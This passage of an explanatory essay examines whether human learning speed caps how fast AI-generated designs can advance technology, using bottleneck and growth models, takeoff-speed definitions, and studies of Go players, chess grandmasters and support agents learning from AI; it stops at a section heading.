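# Whether human learning speed bounds how fast AI-guided technological progress can move

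## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human learning speed is how much new knowledge or skill people gain per unit of time, measured by what they can do or explain afterwards. It matters to technology forecasts because AI systems can now produce proofs, programs and molecular designs faster than people can study them. If technology advances only when people learn, human learning speed may limit how fast technology advances, however good the AI becomes.

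Writers disagree about how much this matters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological development in less than a decade, and they worry that people will struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes nearly the reverse risk, that AI discoveries will go unused because no human institution can understand or implement them. Both could be right about different technologies.

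### One design, from output to use

Suppose an AI system proposes a new molecule for treating type 2 diabetes. The molecule is an AI-generated design, a term that covers any plan, proof, program, molecule, device or procedure whose main content came from an AI system. Four steps take it from a computer to a patient.

*Generating* means producing the design, which is a chemical structure and perhaps a recipe for making it. Nobody has to learn anything for this beyond what they need to know to ask for the design.

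*Checking* means establishing that a design is correct or works, with or without knowing why. For a drug, that means tests in cells and animals, then trials in patients. People learn from these tests whether the drug lowers blood sugar, for example, at what dose and with what side effects. But much of the time is spent waiting rather than learning. A trial that follows patients for a year would still take a year if its organisers could read a thousand times faster.

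*Understanding*, a step that consists entirely of learning, means being able to explain why the design works, predict when it will fail and adapt it without help from AI. A pharmacologist who understood the molecule could say what it acts on in the body, which patients should avoid it and how to alter it for them.

*Implementing* means putting the design to use. Chemists scale up the recipe, factory staff learn to run the process, and doctors learn when to prescribe the tablet. All of them must learn something, but usually far less than the pharmacologist, and little of it is about why the molecule works.

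The steps need not come in this order, and some designs skip one. For example, an AI system might fix a small bug in a program, an automatic test suite might check the fix, and a script might install it, without any person learning anything. How much people must learn therefore depends on the design and the rules that govern it, and a figure for drugs will not apply to software. Nobody appears to have measured a general human learning speed for AI-generated designs, so the evidence has to come from separate fields, each with its own steps and delays.

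### Checking without understanding

Checking and understanding are easy to confuse because in ordinary research the same people often do both at once. Doctors know that the diabetes drug metformin works, and they did not wait to find out exactly how before prescribing it. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, as Asimov Press recounts, and scientists still do not fully understand its mechanism of action.

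The same essay points out a limit to the example. Metformin emerged from a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine through chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials, so people knew a great deal about it even without understanding the mechanism. A molecule from an AI system could arrive with no such history. Still, the case seems to conflict with the essay's claim that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. The claim is most plausible if "interpret" means something modest, such as knowing the dose, benefits and hazards well enough to license a drug. But then people may need to learn little about each design, which would make the limit on progress correspondingly loose. The essay treats legibility as a matter of degree and leaves open how much people need to know before they can act on what AI discovers.

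Part of the dispute is about what counts as progress, which measuring how fast people learn cannot settle. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) contrasts two accounts from the philosophy of science. On a knowledge-based account, every correct new result is progress. On the understanding-based account, which the paper adopts, a correct result is only potential progress until members of the scientific community can explain it, criticise it and build on it. A million verified but unexamined AI findings would therefore be an enormous advance on the first account but mostly potential progress on the second.

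The choice of definition matters less for technology. A tablet that lowers blood sugar does so however philosophers define progress. If technological progress means growth in what people can accomplish with the designs in use, the definition doesn't include understanding, and anyone who thinks progress requires understanding has to give a further reason. That reason might be safety or law, or that inventors need to understand one design before they can arrive at the next.

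The same paper predicts that if AI output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it, the share of verified findings that people understand will fall. This follows from arithmetic alone, and the share could fall even if the number of findings people understand rose every year.

### What "bound" can mean

The claim that human learning bounds progress can mean a cap, a lag or a selective slowdown. These have very different consequences, and two terms from the study of production help distinguish them. Latency is the time one design takes to pass through a step. Throughput is the number of designs that pass through the step per unit of time. A step can have both long latency and high throughput. For example, a university takes years to educate each student but graduates thousands every year.

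A *cap* is a limit on throughput. Suppose that people can learn what they need to know about 500 designs a year, and that AI systems generate 1,000. Only 500 reach use, and the queue grows by 500 a year. If the AI systems improve and generate 10,000 a year, still only 500 reach use. Human learning is then a *bottleneck*, a step whose speed limits the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a claim of this form, that science can accelerate at most about tenfold if a tenth of scientific labour has to be done in sequence. But the slow step in that paper is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the one before. The paper attributes the ceiling to the logic of cumulative discovery, so an argument for a cap need not be about human learning.

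A *lag* comes from latency, which here is the time people take to learn a design. Suppose there are enough people to handle every design, but each design takes them five years to learn. The designs that enter use this year are then the ones that AI systems generated five years ago. If the number generated doubles every year, only one design enters use for every 32 generated that year, but the number entering use still doubles every year.

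A lag becomes a cap only if inventors cannot begin the next design until people have learned from the last one. The five years then recur with every generation of designs, so twenty generations take a century. Much therefore depends on whether an AI system can go on to the next design without waiting for people to learn from the last one.

In a *selective slowdown*, human learning speed limits only the technologies that people insist on understanding. They might require this understanding for a reactor but not for a phone game. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* leans toward this approach. It recommends focusing efforts at understanding on the findings whose failure would do the most harm, and it accepts that a research process may sometimes suspend or defer the requirement to understand. The total effect depends on how many technologies are subject to the requirement and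 how much everything else relies on them. Since people chose the limit, they can also lift it, and rivals or customers may press them to.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If engineers need three years to master a new kind of machine, that is good evidence of a lag. It is evidence of a cap only under further conditions, such as a shortage of engineers or a need to master one machine before anyone can design its successor.

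### Takeoff, and what is taking off

Discussions of AI and the pace of progress often use the word takeoff, which here means the transition from AI that matches people at some tasks to AI far beyond them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter summarised by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. He measures from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when it becomes radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

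These spans allow very different amounts of human learning. Decades are long enough to educate a new generation of engineers. Months or a few years are long enough for a training course or a degree. In minutes to days, hardly anyone could learn anything of substance, so people would have to rely on what they understood about the technology at the start.

Bostrom's model of the process is a ratio:

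Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. At first most of the effort comes from people, so how fast they learn affects optimization power. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own actions become the main source of its further improvement. After that, human learning has little effect on the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance unless people stay involved, for instance by requiring human approval of each new version. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author reconstructed his argument in ten steps and doubted that it holds. The guide also reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would not speed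 up progress very much because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

AI progress could be slow for reasons other than how fast people learn. The reference entry *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, and gives two possible causes. The learning algorithms may be too demanding for the available hardware, or the AI may need feedback from the real world that arrives only in real time.

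Bostrom's categories describe how intelligent the machines become, but do not by themselves describe what happens to hospitals, factories or power grids. Tom Davidson separates the two in the *Takeoff speeds report*. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff* is how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson puts a significant effect at about $5 trillion a year added to world output, and gives a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth as an example of a transformative one.

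Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can differ in speed, and either can be the faster. If regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles kept highly capable AI out of the economy and gave way only over decades, a fast capability takeoff would come with a slow impact takeoff. If organisations adopted more advanced systems with shorter delays than earlier ones, the effects would arrive faster than the capabilities did. Human learning could contribute to either pattern. The effects come later when people need years of retraining, and sooner when an AI system explains itself well or needs no explaining. *What will be left for us to work on?* uses electricity to draw a similar distinction between invention, such as the discovery of the principles of electromagnetism, and the later innovation that leads to economic effects.

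Economic output gives a way to time the impact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Davidson cites, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Four years is about the length of a university degree. World output has recently taken about two decades to double, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. Bostrom's slow takeoff, by contrast, lasts at least decades. Davidson prefers to measure impact by the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 20% because he expects people would struggle to keep up with growth that fast.

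Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year, so even his measure of capability assumes some human adaptation. He also warns that his impact figures do not account for various possible delays. A forecast of a short impact takeoff from such a model is therefore not evidence that people will learn quickly. A later section examines how these models work.

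### The argument in premises

Put as a series of steps, the case for a human limit runs as follows:

1. Technological progress requires people to learn something about each new design.
2. People cannot learn much faster than they do now.
3. No route from an AI system's output to use in the world avoids that learning.
4. Therefore human learning speed bounds technological progress.

Premise 1 describes how designs reach use today, and its strength depends on how much "something" covers. Knowing a dose, as a doctor does, is a much lighter requirement than understanding a mechanism, as a pharmacologist does. Such requirements are easy to conflate. One questionnaire item in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) covers the rate at which the scientific community can absorb, verify, conceptually integrate and build upon a vastly increased volume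 of findings, on a scale from an insignificant to a major limit. A respondent who chose "major" might have been thinking of slow checking or slow understanding. More automatic checkers would help with slow checking but might do nothing for slow understanding.

MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect deny that premise 1 will keep holding for technology. They expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers, while technology develops much faster, especially in fields such as mathematics that can advance by pure reasoning or simulation.

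Premise 2 is about individuals, but throughput also depends on how many people study AI-generated designs. If twice as many do, twice as many designs may get through without anybody learning faster. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) raises the prospect of AI-generated theories that people find difficult to evaluate, interpret or even comprehend. If a theory were truly beyond human comprehension, the obstacle would be what people can understand rather than how fast they learn, so more time would not help. People would have to either use the theory without understanding it or do without it.

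Premise 3 is the one that AI progress itself seems most likely to undermine. Machines may take over checking, and robots may take over building. In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work by following instructions that an AI system gives and adjusts as they go. They may need to learn much less than a trained worker would. But people can also make premise 3 true by rule if they keep a human in the loop, which means that work cannot proceed until a person has reviewed, approved or performed a step.

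Even if all three premises hold, human learning speed sets a firm cap on progress only if the benefit from each hour of learning is also limited. The premises limit how many designs people can absorb, but progress also depends on how much each design is worth. One vaccine that prevents a common cancer may do more good than a hundred slightly better painkillers, and need no more learning. If AI systems produce designs that deliver more for every hour people spend learning about them, progress could speed up even if people learned no faster.

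The following sections test each premise against the evidence, starting with how a slow human step affects a process in which everything else gets faster.

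## When a slow human step limits the whole process

Suppose a firm needs 100 weeks to bring a new industrial pump into use. Design takes 50 weeks. People then spend 20 weeks learning how the design works and checking it, and 30 weeks on physical work such as building prototypes, running them and setting up a production line. These made-up numbers illustrate how much AI could shorten a project if people learn no faster than they do now.

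If an AI system produces the design instantly, the project takes 50 weeks, half the original time. If people also learn and check in half the time, it takes 40 weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If nobody has to learn or check anything, it takes 30 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. Those 30 weeks are all physical work, so better design or faster learning would not bring the pump into use any sooner.

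The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Let the original time be 1, let p be the share of that time that speeds up, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up. The new time is (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Design is half of the pump project, so faster design alone can't make the project more than twice as fast. An AI system that designs ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 1.8, and one that designs a hundred times as fast gives 1.98.

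Learning matters more as the other steps get faster. Before AI, removing the 20 weeks of learning and checking would have cut the project from 100 weeks to 80, making it 1.25 times as fast. Once design is instant, removing them cuts the project from 50 weeks to 30, making it 1.67 times as fast. Faster design therefore gives the firm a much stronger reason to shorten or skip the learning, even though people learn at the same speed as before.

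The calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that AI leaves the remaining steps unchanged, but neither has to be true. If engineers can study the design while others build the prototype, the 20 weeks of learning fit inside the 30 weeks of physical work, and the project takes 30 weeks without anyone learning faster. But an AI-generated pump might be so unlike earlier pumps that people need 40 weeks to learn it. If the steps still follow one another, the project would then take 70 weeks even with instant design, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

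### When a delay lowers the growth rate

Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes. Growth also depends on how many projects finish each year, which a constant delay does not reduce, as in the earlier example of a five-year lag.

Suppose the best pump that AI systems can design doubles in performance every year, and people are always six months behind but absorb designs as fast as they arrive. The pumps in use have about 71% of the performance of the best designs, but their performance also doubles every year. More generally, if the best design improves as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time in years, the technology in use improves as e^(g(t − 0.5)), which grows at the same rate g.

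Growth slows if the delay keeps getting longer. If people fall another six months behind the latest designs every year, the technology in use advances by only six months' worth of designs each year, half as fast as it would with a constant delay.

A slow human step limits the whole process when the queue behind it keeps growing. Suppose AI systems produce 120 designs a year and people can absorb 100. After five years, 100 designs are waiting, and a new one waits a year. After ten years, the wait is two years. If people take the designs in order, they absorb ten months' worth every twelve months, however fast the AI systems improve.

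A queue can have long waits without growing, though. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles designs that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). A reviewer who can handle 100 designs a year and receives 90 takes about five weeks to return each one on average. If 99 arrive each year, the average rises to a full year, but all 99 still get through, so throughput has gone up. Review delays, such as those for AI-written software covered in a later section, are therefore evidence that people are holding back growth only if the backlog keeps rising.

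Even a growing queue of designs limits how many are used more than it limits their value, because people can choose the best designs instead of taking the oldest first. The best 100 of 1,000 designs will probably be better than the best 100 of 120. How much better depends on how widely the designs vary in quality and on whether anyone can rank them without studying each one.

Even a constant delay lowers growth if, as noted earlier, each generation of a technology has to wait until people understand the last. Suppose an AI system takes six months to design a generation of pumps, and people then take six months to understand it well enough to specify the next. One generation arrives each year. Instant design would raise that to two, and no further improvement in the AI system could raise it again. The six months of human delay that cost nothing in growth when people were merely behind now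 set the maximum rate:

Growth rate = ln(improvement per generation) / (AI time + human time)

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that first circulated in 2017, includes a model in which each new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, becomes useful only after human researchers invent a product that implements it. The next general-purpose technology cannot arrive until people have seen the last one in use. AI shortens the wait for each general-purpose technology, but humans still do the research on the product. If the number of researchers stayed the same, growth would level off at a rate set by the human research.

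In the model, however, the number of researchers falls and growth tapers off to zero. Whoever invents a product profits from it only until the next technology displaces it. As AI brings that moment closer, the profit shrinks until nobody pays for human research. The economists point out that this would not happen if AI could also do the second stage, or if speeding up the first stage cost money, since nobody would pay to accelerate a stage whose results go unused. A human stage in every cycle is enough to create the ceiling, but the collapse also depends on incentives to invest.

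The slow step need not be human. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought identifies two main obstacles to rapid AI progress, one of which is that training each new generation of AI systems could take months. Forethought thinks there are plausible workarounds, but without them, the delay would remain even if people were removed from the process.

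### How easily AI can replace human learning

In the pump project, AI either did a step or left it to people. In practice it may do part of the learning step, for example by running the checks or by answering an engineer's questions so that she needs to read less. Economists often describe such partial replacement with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)A^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the rate at which new technology comes into use, L is human learning effort and A is AI effort. The weight a sets how much human learning counts, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures this ease as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that producers choose when their relative price changes by 1%. L and A are both set to 1 to represent today, which makes Y equal to 1 as well.

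When L stays at 1 and A grows without limit, a negative r makes A^r shrink towards zero. Only the human term remains, so Y approaches a^(1/r). With a = 0.2, this ceiling is 5 times today's output if r = −1 (0.2^(−1)) and 3,125 times if r = −0.2 (0.2^(−5)). At r = 0 the function becomes L^a × A^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. If r is above zero, AI could produce new technology with no human learning.

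When r = −1, the function becomes Amdahl's law, Y = 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/A), where a/L is the time people spend learning and (1 − a)/A is the time everything else takes. Learning took 20 of the pump project's 100 weeks, so the project would run 5 times as fast if design and physical work took no time.

The table shows output relative to today for several values of r. In every row a = 0.2 and human learning effort stays the same.

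| r | Elasticity of substitution | AI effort × 2 | AI effort × 10 | AI effort × 1,000 | Unlimited AI effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.71 | 4.9 | 20 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 5.8 | 97 | 3,125 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 251 | No ceiling |

Much of the disagreement over whether human learning bounds progress is about the value of r. Two people could agree on how fast humans learn, how much weight learning has and how capable AI will become, yet their estimates of the ceiling would differ by a factor of more than 600 if one thought r was −1 and the other thought it was −0.2.

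Small changes in AI effort provide very little information about r. When AI effort doubles, output rises by 67% if r is −1 and by 73% if r is −0.2, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note about computing power rather than human learning, criticises economists' estimates on similar grounds. Many come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but forecasts about AI apply them to changes of several orders of magnitude. The note adds that economists use this function mostly because its theoretical properties are convenient.

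For any negative r, the ceiling is proportional to L. If twice as many people studied AI-generated designs, or each person learned twice as fast, the ceiling would double from 5 to 10 or from 3,125 to 6,250, depending on r. Human learning speed therefore affects the ceiling, but a plausible change in it matters much less than a plausible change in r.

If a strict rule requires a fixed number of hours of human study for every design, and AI cannot supply any of those hours, r falls to its lowest extreme and Y equals the smaller of L and A. More AI effort then adds nothing unless people also study more. A requirement for human understanding would work this way if nobody found a way to reduce the hours per design.

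There seems to be no estimate of r for human learning and AI effort. The available estimates are for other inputs and vary widely. Forethought reports that the research institute Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing as a guide to AI research, which gives an r of about −0.4. If cognitive labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited cognitive labour could then make AI software progress about 6 times as fast. Economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Its view relies on judgement, informed partly by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant cognitive labour.

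Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the function and got different results. Estimating the elasticity for learning will be even harder, because companies record their spending on computers and staff but hardly anyone records learning.

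### Bottlenecks in economists' models

Aghion and colleagues apply the constant-elasticity function to the tasks involved in producing ideas, with r below zero. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest inputs limit output. If machines do some research tasks and the supply of machines keeps growing, human researchers eventually become the limit. A one-off increase in machines' share of these tasks then raises the level of technology but, under the usual assumptions, does not change the long-run growth rate.

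The result is different if machines keep taking over tasks. Suppose they take over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year. After seven years people do fewer than half of the original tasks, so a fixed number of researchers can put about twice as much effort into each remaining task. This raises the long-run growth rate. The same could happen with learning. If engineers had to study only half of each design, they could study twice as many designs. The human limit would keep rising as long as the amount people must learn about each design kept shrinking.

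The chapter also distinguishes a limit of human minds from limits of the world. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier, which economists call the burden of knowledge. AI might avoid this problem by understanding far more of what is known than any person can. But it would still face any shortage of good ideas left to find, and physical laws such as those that limit the efficiency of power plants. If those were the main constraints, progress could slow even if no human had to learn anything.

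In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) quantifies such limits for a laboratory with a fixed budget. His model depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and a bottleneck parameter that corresponds to r. He assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, roughly in line with official statistics. If the bottleneck parameter is −1, making machines infinitely productive at their current tasks would make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

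Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5 times when a third of the work becomes instant. The 2.25 figure is higher because the laboratory also saves the third of its budget that it spent on machine tasks. Spending that money on people gives the human tasks 1.5 times as much labour, so the total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times.

The same effect matters much more in Jones's larger figures. If infinitely productive AI takes over 25% of current human research tasks, progress speeds up at most 4 times. At 90%, the maximum is 225 times, which is the product of two factors of 15. One comes from the tasks that AI makes instant. The other comes from spending the whole budget on the remaining human tasks, which pays for 15 times as much labour on each. Without the extra people, the maximum would be 15 times. A single laboratory might find that many experts at today's wages, as the model assumes, but the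 world as a whole could not do so quickly if the remaining task were understanding advanced designs, which takes years of training.

Jones's evidence on the parameter comes from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. The study used variation in the people on research teams, so it shows how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, not whether AI can make up for a lack of human understanding. Jones also argues from experience. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

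Jones expects the limits to differ by field. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously where nearly all the work is cognitive, as in pure mathematics or software design. In drug development, experiments would limit the gains. He also argues that slow fields affect overall growth more than fast ones, because the economy needs many kinds of technology at once. A selective slowdown in a few essential fields would therefore have a large effect on overall growth.

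Jones also argues that where one mistake can ruin a project, research teams will add checking tasks as they use more AI, and people may have to do some of them. He suggests that AI systems able to verify their own work could be critical to reducing the need for human checking.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, another author of the 2017 chapter, and Tonetti extend this kind of model to the US economy. Their preliminary results suggest that 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. In their model, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research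 tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic, so the exact figures deserve little confidence.

These models treat human labour as an input without separating learning from the rest of it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), for example, Charles Jones describes a remaining human task as deciding which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Someone might need to understand earlier results to choose well, or might only need to know what they want. The models show how a small amount of essential human work could slow everything else, but they don't show that learning is essential.

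### Reorganising work around a scarce input

The main objection to all these ceilings is that people change how they work when an input becomes scarce. Britain's declining dependence on land is a large historical example. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a 2025 study by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, whose data show Britain's population, wages and capital all growing quickly from 1750. If production had needed land as much as before, land rents would have soared. They stayed nearly flat, which suggests that the economy had come to depend less on land. The essay attributes this to steam power, which let coal replace fuel and energy that had come from the land.

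Forethought notes that estimates of r over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. It argues that very fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks. There may also be several ways to get the same result, and producers need only one that avoids the scarce input.

The pump firm could do this by asking for designs built from standard modules. If engineers spent 20 weeks learning a module that went into 40 different pumps, the learning time would average half a week per pump. Independent AI systems could do routine checks, while people studied only the parts whose failure could injure someone. People would still learn at the same speed, but they would have much less to learn before a design could be used.

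Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. Their model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would have strong incentives to aim innovation at the bottlenecks. Coey also notes that in the model a machine replaces a worker at a given task and never helps the worker do it. If AI made people better at the bottleneck tasks, for instance by teaching them, growth could be faster than the model predicts.

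Economists who emphasise bottlenecks have a partial reply. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets firms switch a task from people to machines whenever machines become cheaper, yet growth in their main projection still accelerates slowly. Reorganisation cannot help until a machine can do the task or someone finds a way to do without it, which can take a long time even when the rewards are large. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. According to the essay, land held back British growth for about two centuries before steam. The essay draws only a cautious comparison between land then and labour now, because labour has far more varied uses than farmland and its share of income has fallen little in the 2020s.

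Forethought's suggestion that research could be reorganised within weeks applies to work inside an AI company, where AI systems could rearrange their own work. Removing human learning from medicine or aviation would be harder, because regulators would have to accept a machine's check in place of a person's, and doctors or pilots would have to trust a device that nobody around them could explain. They might agree quickly to a design that tests show to be safe, but if a design's failures are rare and catastrophic, they might agree only after years of argument, or never.

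A low value of r therefore seems a reasonable guess for the first years after AI-generated designs become plentiful, while firms and regulators still work as they did when designs were scarce. It is a much weaker basis for predicting a ceiling that lasts for decades, because given time and a strong incentive, people will probably find ways to use many designs they have barely studied, unless the law forbids it.

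## How fast people learn from machines that outperform them

People will want to study some AI-generated designs, even if they learn to use many others without studying them. The AI systems that produce the designs may also be able to teach people how they work. This bears on the second premise of the argument for a human limit, that people cannot learn much faster than they do now. Teachers, textbooks and practice problems already affect how quickly people learn, so the question is how much faster people could learn with an AI system's help.

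Studies of how fast people learn from AI are easy to misread because AI can improve people's performance without teaching them anything. A driver using a navigation app may reach an unfamiliar address as quickly as a local would, yet be unable to find it again without the app. Researchers therefore usually have to test people without the AI to measure what they have learned.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap". In data on AI use, it is far easier to see people using skills they already have than learning new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper claims only that neither kind of evidence can yet show whether AI is eroding learning at that scale.

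### What Go and chess players learned from stronger programs

Board games provide unusually good evidence. Programs overtook people years ago, professional games leave a complete record, and the players compete without help.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much lower a player's chance of winning was after each move than after the program's preferred move. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so the rise does not simply reflect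 stronger players replacing weaker ones.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data, and after 2016–17 this move tended to come sooner. Before then, original moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

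Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. Quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. The players seem to have learned something general enough to apply in new positions.

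It is less clear that they learned faster per hour of study. Lee Sedol said the match made him realise that "I must study Go more", and if other professionals felt the same, some of the improvement came from extra work. The study also covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research suggested that people learn most from the programs there. Still, play that had barely improved in 66 years got better within about five once players had a better source to learn from, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human learning speed.

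Go players worked out for themselves what to take from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead tried to find concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people directly (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

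They then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and checked whether it improved on other examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They counted a concept as novel if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

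Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
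| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour works because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which lets White give up the queen, normally a disaster, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

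The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, although nobody could say exactly what the concept was. Schut and colleagues described it as involving small provocations that serve long-term aims, but warned that this description might not capture the whole idea. So a person can learn to apply a machine's idea in new situations before anyone can put it into words. That would be enough for a chess player, but an engineer who had to explain to a regulator when a design will fail would need to put the idea into words.

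The study had no comparison group, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have realised they should look for strange moves. The filters also favoured ideas that could be taught, at least to another program, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

Chess players trained with computers long before AlphaZero. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Gaessler and Piezunka that such training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Under chess's Elo system, an 11-point advantage gives a player an expected score of about 51.6% against an otherwise equal opponent, and ten years of such gains would give about 65%. Most of the benefit went to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. One possible reason, suggested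 by the AlphaZero experiment, is that top players have already learned what they can from watching a program's moves and need someone to pick out the ideas they have missed.

### New workers who catch up sooner

Most people who learn from AI at work are closer to novices than to grandmasters. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

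New agents gained the most. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the study, reports that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. In a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who received the assistant in their fifth month resolved about 3.2 issues an hour by their tenth month, compared with about 2.6 for agents who never had it.

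These figures describe agents who still had the assistant, so its help could explain them entirely, without any learning. The system sometimes failed without warning, which provided a partial test. During these outages, agents remained more productive than they had been before they first received it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of durable learning, but the outages do not show that agents learned three times as fast. Some of what an agent with the assistant can do at two months must come from the suggestions on the screen, especially as the gains were largest for relatively rare problems, which a new agent has had little chance to practise.

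The assistant also did little for the best agents, whose productivity hardly changed and whose conversations fell slightly in quality. This suggests it mostly passed on what skilled agents already knew. Spreading existing expertise faster would help a factory train staff on a new process. But the result is weaker evidence about how fast people can learn designs that no person has yet understood, because an AI system would have no experienced colleagues' methods to copy.

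### When AI does the practice

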